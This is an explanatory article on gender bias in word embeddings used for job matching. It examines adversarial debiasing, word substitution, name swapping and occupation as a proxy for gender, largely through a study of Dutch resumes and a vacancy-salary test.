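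The researchers trained word2vec only on the vacancies, so words that occur only in resumes presumably had no vectors and were left out of the average. For the word substitution version, they applied their eleven-row list and retrained word2vec. For the adversarial version, they kept the original embedding and passed each document vector through a neural network that changed it.

### A network that learns to hide gender

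The adversarial network has three parts, and two of them train against each other:

1. A generator takes a resume's vector and produces a new vector of 300 numbers.
2. A classifier uses the new vector to predict which industry groups the person chose.
3. An adversary uses the same new vector to predict the person's gender.
4. After each batch of resumes, the program adjusts the classifier and the adversary to make better predictions. It adjusts the generator to help the classifier and hinder the adversary.

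If the adversary gives a probability $p$ that a person is female, and $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, its loss on that resume is

$$-\bigl[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

A confident correct answer costs almost nothing. Answering 0.5 costs 0.69, and a confident wrong answer costs much more. The classifier has the same kind of loss for each industry group. Rus and colleagues add the two losses together:

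$$L=\alpha L_{\text{cla}}+\beta L_{\text{adv}}$$

They set both weights to 1. A larger $\beta$ pushes the generator harder to hide gender, which usually makes the industry predictions somewhat worse.

The plus sign is confusing, because a generator that minimised $L$ would make gender easier to predict. According to the accompanying text, the adversary's loss should be as large as possible, so the generator should minimise $\alpha L_{\text{cla}}-\beta L_{\text{adv}}$ while the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) describes a common technique that allows a plus sign, called a gradient reversal layer. During training, each part of a network receives a gradient, which determines how to change its numbers to reduce the loss. The layer sits in front of the adversary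 and passes vectors through unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back. The adversary then learns to predict gender, and the part that produces the vectors learns to prevent it. The formula makes sense if the Dutch study's code did something equivalent.

Rus and colleagues don't report results with $\beta=0$, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the adversary. The generator compresses 300 numbers through layers of 128 units and only needs to preserve what helps predict industries, so it might lose some gender information even without the adversary.

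### How well the classifier predicted gender

| Vectors | AUC | Accuracy | Woman–man pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 86% | 6 in 100 |
| Word substitution | 0.93 | 85% | 7 in 100 |
| Adversarial (mean of five runs) | 0.82 | 82% | 18 in 100 |

Rus and colleagues report 92% instead of 93% for word substitution in their conference slides. Either way, substitution left almost all of the gender signal in place.

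The study used a single split, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. With about 271,000 test resumes, the AUC has a sampling error of about 0.0005, so the choice of test resumes doesn't explain a fall of one point. Random variation in training word2vec might explain it, since the researchers trained it only once on each text, and a second run on the unaltered vacancies could also have given 0.93. The result is therefore good evidence that substitution removed little of the gender signal, but only weak evidence that it removed any.

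The labels are another source of error, because a first name doesn't always reveal a person's gender. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, and women and men are about equally common, a true AUC of $A$ appears as

$$(1-2e)A+e$$

With 2% of the labels wrong, a measured 0.94 would correspond to a true value of about 0.96. Random label errors therefore make the leakage look smaller than it is. The study does not cover people with ambiguous names, and Rus and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out non-binary people.

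The adversarial figure of 0.82 is less certain. The researchers don't specify whether it is the score of the adversary used in training, which had one hidden layer, or of a new classifier trained on the finished vectors. If it is the adversary's, a new classifier might recover more gender information, because the generator learned to fool only that adversary. Anyone with the data could check by freezing the generator and training several new classifiers on its output.

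The table also gives some reason to suspect that the AUC of 0.82 is too low. If a classifier's scores for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 86% corresponds to an AUC of 0.94, and 85% to 0.93, exactly as in the first two rows. An accuracy of 82% should correspond to an AUC of about 0.90, but the table has 0.82 for both. Accuracy and AUC coincide when the AUC is computed from yes-or-no answers instead of scores, because every pair of a woman and a man with the same answer then counts as half right. That may have happened here, in which case the AUC really fell from 0.94 to roughly 0.90. Alternatively, adversarial training may have produced scores with an unusual distribution.

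Even if we take the result at face value, the adversarial vectors are far from gender-neutral. A classifier using them correctly predicts the gender of 82% of people, 30 percentage points more than it would by always answering "man".

### Predicting industries

Rus and colleagues also tested how well the vectors predicted the industry groups each person had chosen, because hiding gender is easy if all other information can be lost too.

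| Measure | Original | Word substitution | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| True positive rate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Statistical parity | 0.076 | 0.760 (probably 0.076) | 0.060 |

The true positive rate, the share of people's chosen groups that the classifier found, was 0.37 with the original vectors and 0.21 with the adversarial ones. It fell much more for legal work, from 0.45 to 0.09, than for technology, from 0.51 to 0.43.

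The accuracy of 0.89 is weak evidence that the adversarial vectors kept the information that matters for jobs, though Rus and colleagues take it as a sign that they did. Job seekers chose an average of 2.3 groups out of 21, so a classifier that always answered "no" would also be right 89% of the time.

The figures for single industries are more encouraging but hard to interpret. None fell by more than two points in the adversarial version. The study labels them accuracies, but the figure for legal work is 0.85, and answering "no" for everyone would score 97% because so few people chose that group. The overall accuracy is also higher than the figure for any single industry, which is impossible for a weighted mean. The single-industry figures may be AUCs, which the researchers say they also computed. If so, the classifier could still rank people by their interest in an industry nearly as well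 as before, and it missed more interested people mainly because it answered "yes" less readily.

### Statistical parity

Statistical parity compares how often a classifier gives a positive answer for each gender. For one industry, with $\hat y=1$ meaning that the classifier predicts an interest in it, the gap is

$$\bigl\lvert P(\hat y=1\mid\text{woman})-P(\hat y=1\mid\text{man})\bigr\rvert$$

A gap of zero means the classifier predicts a group equally often for women and men. The largest gap with the original vectors was 0.267, for administrative and secretarial work. In the data, 38% of the women and 10% of the men had chosen that group, a difference of 0.286. The classifier was mostly reproducing a real difference in what people had chosen. To reach parity, it would have to predict the group for men who hadn't chosen it, or miss it for women who had.

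The overall value of 0.760 for word substitution must be a misprint. The text describes the result as similar to the original, and no industry has a gap above 0.271. Weighting each industry's gap by the number of people who chose it gives 0.076, the same as for the original vectors.

The adversarial vectors reduced the overall gap by 21%, but fewer positive predictions could account for the whole improvement. A classifier that makes no positive predictions has perfect parity. For customer service, the gap fell from 0.039 to 0.001 while the true positive rate fell from 0.12 to 0.01, so the classifier had almost stopped predicting that group for anyone. Overall, the true positive rate fell by 43%, about twice as much as the parity gap.

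### The salary test

The last test resembles a simple job recommender. Rus and colleagues took 10,000 resumes (4,827 from women and 5,173 from men) and 23,501 vacancies with stated salaries from June 2020 to June 2021. They matched each resume with the vacancy whose vector was nearest in Euclidean distance, then compared the hourly pay of the jobs matched with women and with men.

| Vectors | Women, mean | Men, mean | Gap in means | Gap in medians |
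|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €25.28 | €26.09 | €0.81 | €0.22 |
| Word substitution | €25.19 | €26.14 | €0.95 | €0.67 |
| Adversarial | €27.06 | €27.15 | €0.09 | €0.33 |

By the study's estimates, the gaps in means amount to €1,680, €1,900 and €180 a year.

Word substitution probably didn't change the gap, although the measured gap was larger with it. The standard deviations and group sizes imply a standard error of about €0.20 on each gap, which is more than the €0.14 difference between the first two. Substitution also had mixed effects across industries, narrowing the gap in 13 and widening it in 7.

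The adversarial network's reduction of €0.72 is harder to attribute to chance, but some gap may remain, since the data are compatible with one of up to about €0.48. The median gap rose from €0.22 to €0.33, although medians are too noisy here to prove that anything got worse. Some industries improved a great deal, such as legal work, where the gap in men's favor fell from €3.90 to €0.19. But in education and research, women had been matched with jobs that paid €1.39 more than men's, and afterwards men's paid €1.41 more.

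A bigger problem is that nobody measured whether the recommended jobs suited the people. A recommender that picked vacancies at random would have no gender gap on average, but it would be useless. The industry figures are weak evidence that the matches became less specific, because the mean pay of matched jobs differed less between industries. For women interested in production work, it rose from €21.69 to €24.39, but for women interested in policy and executive jobs it rose only from €29.90 to €30.35. Rus and colleagues welcome the higher pay for both genders, but a better-paid recommendation helps only someone who could get the job.

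They acknowledge that they had no data on the quality of the matches, and they list this as future work in their slides. Later work by the first author addresses parts of the problem on other data. In *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*, Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026) measure how often a recommended job matches the candidate's industry, discipline and seniority. They use data from the German platform XING and compare groups by country and paid membership, not by gender. In *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) are more cautious than the 2022 study about what such methods achieve. They write that altering data before training cannot fully remove bias, and that claiming otherwise can lead to "fairness washing". IR Anthology's *Clara Rus*, a list of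 the first author's publications up to mid-2026, contains no follow-up on the Dutch resumes.

### What two replaced words do to an average

Word substitution can change a document vector in two ways. It replaces words in the resume itself, and retraining changes the vectors of all the other words. To separate the two, imagine rotating the new embedding so that it lines up with the old one as well as possible. For a resume of $n$ words, with $v$ for the old vectors, $v'$ for the new ones and $r(w)$ for the replacement of word $w$, the document vector changes by

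$$d'-d=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(v_{r(w_i)}-v_{w_i}\bigr)}_{\text{replaced words}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(v'_{r(w_i)}-v_{r(w_i)}\bigr)}_{\text{retraining}}$$

The first sum is zero for every word that isn't on the list. Suppose a 300-word resume contains "she" once and "her" once, all word vectors have length 1, and each of these two words has a cosine of 0.5 with its replacement. Each word is then a distance of 1 from its replacement, so the replacements move the average by at most $2/300\approx0.007$. If two random words in the resume have a cosine of 0.1, the average has a length of about 0.32. The replacements then turn it by at most about one degree, so the old and new document vectors have a cosine of at least about 0.9998.

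A small shift in resume scores can still affect gender prediction if it is consistently in one direction for women and the other for men. In the earlier example of a 300-word resume, a gendered word had a projection of 0.6 on the gender direction, and the job-related words together contributed about 0.017. If these values are positive in women's resumes and negative in men's, the two gendered words add 0.004 to a woman's score and subtract 0.004 from a man's. The average scores for women and men are then about 0.041 apart, and removing the two gendered words narrows the gap to 0.033. If the scores are normally distributed and their spread stays the same, that would lower an AUC of 0.94 to just under 0.90. If only one resume in five contained such words, the AUC would fall to about 0.93.

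These inputs are invented, so the match with the measured 0.93 proves nothing. But they suggest that two gendered words in every resume would have visibly changed the results, and that most resumes probably have fewer. This is a conjecture, because Rus and colleagues don't report how many words they replaced.

Retraining could have a much larger effect because it changes the vectors of all 300 words. If each vector moves by 0.05 in an unrelated direction, the movements mostly cancel and the average shifts by about $0.05/\sqrt{300}\approx0.003$. If they all move in the same direction, the average shifts by the full 0.05, more than seven times the limit for the two replaced words. But if women's and men's resumes shifted together, a newly trained classifier would adjust, and gender would not be hidden. To hide gender, retraining has to bring the words typical of women's resumes closer to those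 typical of men's.

The co-occurrence table gives little reason to expect this, because words such as "nurse" and "caregiver" keep their shared contexts. The vacancies may also have contained few gendered pronouns to replace, since job advertisements usually address the reader as "you" and rarely need "he" or "she". This is also a conjecture, and counting the pronouns would settle it.

### Would a longer list have helped?

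Rus and colleagues suspected that their word list was too short or badly chosen. Other studies suggest that a better list would have helped a little. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used American resumes whose writers had stated their own gender. They removed the names and matched women with men in similar occupations. Deleting 29 gendered words, including "waitress", "fraternity" and "chairman", then lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.75. Their classifier used weighted word counts, which give each word its own number, so deleting a word removed its signal completely. In an average of word vectors, the same word would have had much less influence even before it was deleted.

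They also tried averaged word2vec vectors, with names, gendered words and hobbies removed. The AUC was 0.68 with the ordinary embedding and 0.67 after hard debiasing, the same one-point fall that word substitution produced on the Dutch resumes. More thorough editing of the text doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found that removing names and neutralising gendered nouns did not stop classifiers from reliably predicting gender from German resumes written by language models.

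Removing gendered words works much better on texts that are full of them. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, half for women and half for men, with biographies that contained names, pronouns and titles. They averaged pretrained fastText vectors, which are similar to word2vec vectors, and gave them to a gender classifier along with details such as education and experience. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on the original biographies and 74.5% accurate on versions without the explicit gender words. The researchers didn't retrain the embedding, so the 24-point drop came entirely from changing the documents.

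Text editing also worked better than adversarial training in that experiment. A model that scored applicants from the edited biographies gave women and men more similar scores than an adversarially trained model that used the originals. The Dutch study found the opposite, but names had been removed from its resumes before the comparison, so the AUC of 0.94 measured the gender signal that remained without the most obvious clues.

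## First names as carriers of gender

Word substitution turns "Mary is a nurse. She works nights" into "Mary is a nurse. They work nights", but the name still signals gender. In the training text, "Mary" and "John" occur near the same words as "she" and "he", so those words stay associated with one gender after the pronouns become neutral. In a resume, the applicant's name usually reveals their gender on its own.

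The effect on training is visible in a variant of the invented example of "bossy" and "assertive". Suppose writers sometimes use a name instead of a pronoun:

| Word | she | he | Mary | John | meeting | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bossy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| assertive | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| noisy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

With positive PMI, merging "she" and "he" raises the cosine between "bossy" and "assertive" only from 0.18 to 0.25, whereas it rose to 1 in the version without names. The columns for "Mary" and "John" still distinguish the two adjectives, and the cosine reaches 1 only if those columns are merged too.

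A name is one word among hundreds in a resume, so it has little weight in an average of word vectors. Software that processes the words individually can use it much more easily. All the language models tested in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) correctly classified its lists of men's and women's names. An employer can delete the name from a resume. The Dutch resumes contained no names, but any names in the vacancies could still have influenced the embedding.

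Some newer studies test names and gendered words separately. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, changes both in its main comparison. In another version, it changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male" and keeps the name. Word substitution similarly leaves texts with neutral pronouns and a gendered name.

### How much gender a name's vector contains

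Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 50 names that Americans give to both girls and boys and measured how closely each name's GloVe vector was associated with female words. The strength of this association had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census. The vectors therefore reflect roughly how often a name belongs to a woman, which is more information than a yes-or-no label.

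Clustering name vectors reveals this pattern without gender labels. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) used k-means to sort the word2vec vectors of more than 6,000 first names into twelve clusters. Two clusters were 98% female, and two others were 4% and 5% female. Some of the rest reflected ethnicity more than gender, including one that was 70% Hispanic and 56% female. The name clusters still differed strongly by gender in the hard-debiased embedding.

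Dev and Phillips used names to find a gender direction. If $s$ is the average vector of ten common female names and $m$ that of ten common male names, the direction is

$$v=\frac{s-m}{\lVert s-m\rVert}$$

They removed this direction from every word vector and compared the result with two other methods: removing a direction based on gendered word pairs, and randomly flipping gendered words in the training text. The table gives scores on the Embedding Coherence Test, where 1 means professions rank in the same order by closeness to the male average as to the female average.

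| Method | Averages of gendered words | Averages of names |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| Flipping half of the gendered words | 0.983 | 0.714 |
| Removing the word-pair direction | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Removing the name direction | 0.943 | 0.999 |

The 0.999 is almost guaranteed if the test uses the same twenty names that define the direction. Subtracting the components of $s$ and $m$ along $v$ makes the two averages identical, so they must rank the professions in the same order. The 0.943 and 0.935 are more informative, because they show that a direction found from names also reduces bias measured with gendered words, and that a direction found from gendered words also reduces bias measured with names. Flipping does not similarly reduce bias measured with names.

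Dev and Phillips conclude that changing the text is less effective than repairing the vectors. Flipping gendered words in the text also damaged general quality more, lowering the WordSim-353 score from 0.637 to 0.567, while removing either direction from the vectors left it at 0.627 or higher. But flipping reduced the effect size on the Word Embedding Association Test from 1.623 to 1.164, slightly more than removing either direction did. The experiment flipped only gendered words, so it did not test the effect of changing names as well.

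### Pairing James with someone

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap first names along with gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the documents. In those documents, an executive named Tom becomes a woman with a woman's name, and the pronouns still match without a program having to work out whom they refer to.

"He" has an obvious partner in "she", but "James" has none. The researchers used US Social Security records, which count the girls and boys given each name since 1880, and took the 2,500 most common names of each gender. Let $p$ be the number of people with a name who belong to its more common gender, and $q$ the number who belong to the other. If $\pi(i)$ is the female partner of male name $i$, the best set of pairs minimises

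$$\sum_i\sqrt{(p_i-p_{\pi(i)})^2+(q_i-q_{\pi(i)})^2}$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this set. The formula penalises differences in both frequency and gender-specificity (how strongly a name belongs to one gender). Matching on frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, while matching on gender-specificity alone could pair the common "James" with the rare "Sybil".

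The table illustrates these pairs with invented counts. The last column shows what share of each name's occurrences after swapping comes from passages originally about men.

| Pair | First name | Second name | Distance | From passages about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James, Sybil | 1,000 men | 10 women | 990 | 99% |
| John, Taylor | 1,000 men | 700 women, 300 men | 424 | 65% |
| James, Mary | 1,000 men | 1,000 women | 0 | 50% |
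| Jordan, Taylor | 700 men, 300 women | 700 women, 300 men | 0 | 50% |

If half of all passages were swapped, "Sybil" would keep 5 of its own and gain 500 from "James". It would then occur almost entirely in masculine contexts and connect the words in them, much as "James" did. The John–Taylor pair would also produce wrong pronouns. Of the 300 passages about men called Taylor, 150 would refer to John as "she".

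The two names in a pair always end up with the same mix of masculine and feminine contexts. Gender information survives if the mix varies from pair to pair, because a word that often occurs near a pair whose mix is 99% masculine is still recognisably masculine. Birth records are only a rough guide to the mix, which depends on how often the training text mentions each name. For example, one famous politician can make a rare name common in the news.

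### What swapping names achieved

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec on Gigaword, a collection of news text, and on Wikipedia. To test whether a longer list was enough, they also gave hard debiasing the same 5,000 names as extra pairs to equalise. They measured cluster purity with the V-measure, and also measured the association between names and career or family words.

| Text | Method | Fall in cluster purity | Career–family effect size |
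|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | None | – | 1.74 |
| Gigaword | Swapping, with names | 58% | 1.45 |
| Gigaword | Hard debiasing, with names | 11% | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | None | – | 1.88 |
| Wikipedia | Swapping, with names | 39% | 1.65 |
| Wikipedia | Hard debiasing, with names | 1% | 0.85 |

Equalising and swapping each did better on one measure. Equalising moves the vectors for "Mary" and its paired name after training, which directly changes their distances from career and family words. It doesn't separate "nurse" from "receptionist", which training may have placed close together partly because both occurred near women's names. Swapping changes those co-occurrences before training, so it can affect the distance between the two occupations.

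Swapping reduced the career–family effect size surprisingly little, given that each male name now shares its contexts with a female one. Nicknames may be part of the reason. The test's eight male names include Mike, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill, which are mostly short forms. Birth records undercount short forms, so the formula probably paired them with women's names that are much rarer in text. The effect size can also stay high even when the associations weaken.

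The drops in purity depend on t-SNE, so they may partly reflect the order of the words. The classifier test avoids this problem. After names and gendered words were swapped in the Wikipedia text, the classifier still identified the original gender of stereotyped words with 88.9% accuracy. This was significantly lower than for any other method compared, but the swapped words don't explain the large signal that remains. Some of it may come from subject matter, and some from names outside the list.

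Swapping did little harm to the embeddings. Scores on SimLex-999 fell by about 0.005. The researchers also tested analogies that should still hold after debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On Gigaword, the original embedding got 9.3% of them wrong and the best hard-debiased embedding got 27.1% wrong, while the swapping methods produced fewer errors than the original.

### Masking names instead

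A simpler option is to replace every name with the same token. Hargrave did this but also merged gendered words, so that experiment can't separate the two effects. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* tested them separately. Despite the title, this part of the study used ordinary word2vec, trained on a small text. One version merged gendered pairs into joint tokens, and another masked names that Americans had given to more than 10,000 babies since 1880. K-means then sorted 91 stereotyped professions into two clusters.

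| Version | Clustering accuracy (15 runs) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.580 ± 0.028 |
| Gendered words merged | 0.597 ± 0.017 |
| Names masked | 0.584 ± 0.036 |
| Names masked, with gender training | 0.516 ± 0.005 |

The results don't support the study's conclusion that names carry more of the bias than gendered words. Masking names did better than merging gendered words by 0.013, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference if the ± figures are standard deviations, and neither version beat the original text. There was also very little bias to remove. The test counts whichever assignment of clusters to genders fits better, so sorting 91 words at random would give an accuracy of about 54% on average, not far below the original text's 58%.

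The last version did reduce the score. It adds a task to word2vec's training: predicting from each word's vector whether the word is male, female or neutral. The task alone gave 0.574, so the combination worked better than either part, but the study doesn't establish why. It is also unclear on whether the masking covered only the listed names or every named entity, including places and companies.

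Swinger and colleagues argue that removing names is unlikely to be enough. In the Google News embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". They checked 2,713 such combinations, and in 99% the words matched as expected from their associations with names. This figure is less striking because they had selected all the words for their closeness to the same groups of names. Their result shows that deleting names from a finished embedding leaves these associations in place. They didn't retrain the embedding without names, so removing names before training could still weaken the associations.

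### Rose, Mark and Charlotte

Some first names, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words, so a program that swaps every "Mark" for a woman's name will ruin many sentences. Word2vec gives each spelling one vector, so the vector for "Will" mixes the name with the verb even when no names are swapped. Researchers who only want to measure bias can drop such names. Swinger and colleagues left out "May" and "Virginia", and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues discarded the 20% of names whose vectors were least like those of other names. Dev and Phillips avoided ambiguous names such as "Hope", but their lists still include the ambiguous "Victoria", "Carolina" and "Jackson".

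Someone altering a training text can't drop the difficult names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used named entity recognition programs, which label words as people, places or organisations, and swapped only the names labelled as people. These programs make more mistakes with women's names. Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested five of them on American baby names from 1880 to 2018, using short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person". CoreNLP, the software that processed Wikipedia for the name-swapping experiment, labelled "Charlotte" and "Sydney" as cities and "June" as a date. It also missed some men's names, including "Christian" and "Logan". Real sentences contain more clues than these templates, so the error rates may differ in practice.

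A clear gender signal remains when the program recognises only one name of a pair. Suppose "Charlotte" and its paired male name each occur 1,000 times, and the program never recognises "Charlotte" as a person. It changes half of the occurrences of the male name to "Charlotte" but leaves every original "Charlotte" unchanged. The male name then occurs 500 times, always in passages about men, and "Charlotte" occurs 1,500 times, two thirds of them in passages about women.

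### Names used by both genders and names from elsewhere

Swapping a name requires data on how often each gender uses it, while masking requires only that a program recognise it as a name, which is a considerable advantage for names like Taylor. Such names also reveal less about the person in a resume. According to *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024), most language models identified male and female names with over 80% accuracy but recognised fewer than 40% of gender-neutral ones. Adding the person's year of birth didn't improve overall accuracy, although the gender associated with some names has changed over time. A neutral name can still give a false impression, since the models in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* classified most of them as male.

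A US list works poorly for names from many other countries. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested several tools on 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters. A tool based on US Social Security records, the same source that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used, labelled only 3.8% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labelled 28.4%, and 87.7% of those labels matched the name's more common gender. An engineer who relied on the US list would therefore fail to replace many names whose gender a language model can infer.

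Gender is hard to infer from some Chinese names in this spelling. For the most ambiguous ones, Pipal and colleagues found that no tool would be right about more than 52% of people, and always choosing the name's more common gender would be right only 55.5% of the time. They deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the sample isn't typical of Chinese people. Persian names are also difficult to classify. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), two commercial tools disagreed about the gender of 13.2% of Persian names but only 3.5% of English ones.

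Rare names are a problem even within the United States. Mehrabi and colleagues counted 67,698 female and 41,475 male names in the American records, so a list of the 2,500 most common of each includes under 4% of the female names and about 6% of the male ones, though it covers a much larger share of people. Women's names are more varied, so a list with equal numbers probably leaves more women than men with their original names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that future work could match several names of one gender to a single name of the other. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) still used a shorter list, swapping only 29 common names of each gender, such as Michael and Jennifer.

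## Occupation and skills as carriers of gender

A resume without a name still lists a person's past jobs, and most jobs attract more of one gender than the other. Among the Dutch job seekers studied by Rus and colleagues, there were 3.7 women for every man interested in administrative and secretarial work, but 0.08 women for every man interested in technology. Software that can tell these two kinds of work apart can therefore make a good guess at a person's gender, even if its training text contained no gendered words.

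### From a job to a gender

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the signal:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{group})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{group})}=\frac{P(\text{group}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{group}\mid\text{man})}\times\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}$$

The last fraction is the ratio of women to men in the whole data set, 0.94, which gives the odds that a person is a woman. Learning which industry group the person chose multiplies these odds by the share of women who chose that group divided by the share of men who did.

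| Industry group | Women who chose it | Men who chose it | Women per man | Chance that the person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration and secretarial | 38.3% | 9.7% | 3.70 | 79% |
| Medical and healthcare | 19.5% | 5.1% | 3.56 | 78% |
| Policy and executive | 7.7% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 46% |
| Technology | 2.1% | 22.0% | 0.09 | 8% |

(The study prints 1.25 women per man for healthcare, but its own counts give 3.56. For technology it rounds 0.0885 down to 0.08.)

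The gender signal gets stronger when a person chooses several groups. Customer service has 3.55 women per man. If the choices were independent within each gender, the odds that someone who chose both customer service and administration is a woman would be about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. The true odds are probably lower, because the two groups attract many of the same people.

An interest can strongly indicate gender among the people who chose it and still be of little use for classifying everyone else. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between the shares of men and women who have it. Interest in technology alone gives only 0.60, because 78% of the men didn't choose it either, and interest in administration gives 0.64. A rough calculation that again treats the choices as independent gives a little over 0.8 for all 21 together. Resumes describe work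 in much more detail than these choices do, so occupation could account for much of the 0.94 that the Dutch gender classifier reached, though Rus and colleagues didn't test this.

### Fault or content?

A job matcher has to distinguish a secretary from a network engineer to be useful. Occupation can therefore be seen as content the program needs, even though it leaks some information about gender. In the Dutch data, a vector that shows exactly who is interested in technology also predicts gender with an AUC of at least 0.60. Reducing that AUC to 0.5 would require erasing the difference between industries.

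The case for calling it a fault rests on how the imbalance arose. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) appeal to the principle from political philosophy that people should avoid harming others by acting in ways that draw on an earlier injustice and make it worse. If women are rare among surgeons partly because hospitals turned them away, a program that counts being a woman as evidence against being a surgeon adds to that injustice.

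Both answers can be right because they concern different inferences. A matcher has to infer a person's job from the text, but it doesn't need to infer it from the person's gender, at least when the text makes the job clear.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) illustrates the difference with two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models were given a description of a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. With no other information, GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was 67%. The models were then told that one of the two had performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that whoever operated was the doctor, regardless of gender.

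In another experiment, the models first used gender to estimate which of two people was a pilot and which a flight attendant. They then rated someone who heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and judged the man more likely to be a doctor. On seven-point scales for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models condemned someone for using base rates as they had just done. The charge applies better to people than to these models. People who took the same test in 2019 tended to think that some nurses perform surgery, and anyone who thinks so should give the man slightly higher odds. But if no nurse performs surgery, both surgeons are certainly doctors, and the person was inaccurate to judge the man more likely to be one.

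A resume usually states what someone did, as in the surgery case. Gender affects the prediction when the text is ambiguous, as short biographies often are.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from web pages, covering 28 occupations. Half of the biographies had 72 words or fewer. The first sentence of each names the occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They did this once with all the remaining text, and once after deleting the person's first name and eleven words (the forms of "he" and "she", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms).

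Their measure of bias is the gap in true positive rate, which for an occupation $y$ is

$$\text{Gap}_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid\text{woman},\,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=y\mid\text{man},\,Y=y)$$

where $Y$ is the person's real occupation and $\hat Y$ the predicted one. With names and pronouns in the text, a classifier based on which words occur recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points. The gap tended to rise with the share of women in an occupation. Classifiers missed more women in occupations dominated by men, and more men in occupations dominated by women.

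| Input to the classifier | Correlation of gap with share of women, full text | Same, names and pronouns deleted | Predictions that change when gendered words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of fastText word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

For the last column, the researchers took classifiers trained on the full text, removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he". Classifiers that used averages of word vectors were the most sensitive to these changes. The biographies are short, and in 72 words a pronoun has about four times the weight it has in a 300-word resume.

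These gaps can make an imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, but among the surgeons whom the classifier recognised their share was only

$$\frac{0.146\times0.545}{0.146\times0.545+0.854\times0.71}\approx 11.6\%$$

If each round of recruitment drew only on the people recognised in the round before, and the two rates stayed the same, women would be 4.4% of the pool after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds, letting the gap grow as women became rarer. Real professions also gain newcomers, so these figures are a poor forecast, but they show that the software tends to reduce women's share.

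Deleting the names and pronouns made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy about the same. Some occupations still had large gaps, and the gaps still correlated with the occupations' gender balance, at between 0.71 and 0.74. These correlations don't measure how much the gaps shrank, since halving every gap would leave a correlation unchanged.

An uneven gender balance produces a gap only if the text contains some clue to gender besides the deleted words. Without one, female and male surgeons would write the same kinds of biographies, and any classifier would recognise them equally often. Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and women make up 14.6% of surgeons and half of physicians. If the writer mentions being a mother, the odds of surgeon against physician are 0.146 to 0.5, so surgeon is 23% likely. If the writer mentions being a father, the odds are 0.854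 to 0.5, so surgeon is 63% likely. The classifier makes fewer mistakes overall by calling the mother a physician and the father a surgeon.

To find out whether the biographies contained such clues, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns and trained gender classifiers on those of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone could not predict gender. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time using word lists and 68.2% using the neural network, compared with 50% for guessing.

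The words that most consistently allowed the network to identify gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". All five are gendered words missing from the eleven-word substitution list. A longer list would have caught them, so the two accuracy figures probably overstate how much gender signal would remain after a thorough replacement.

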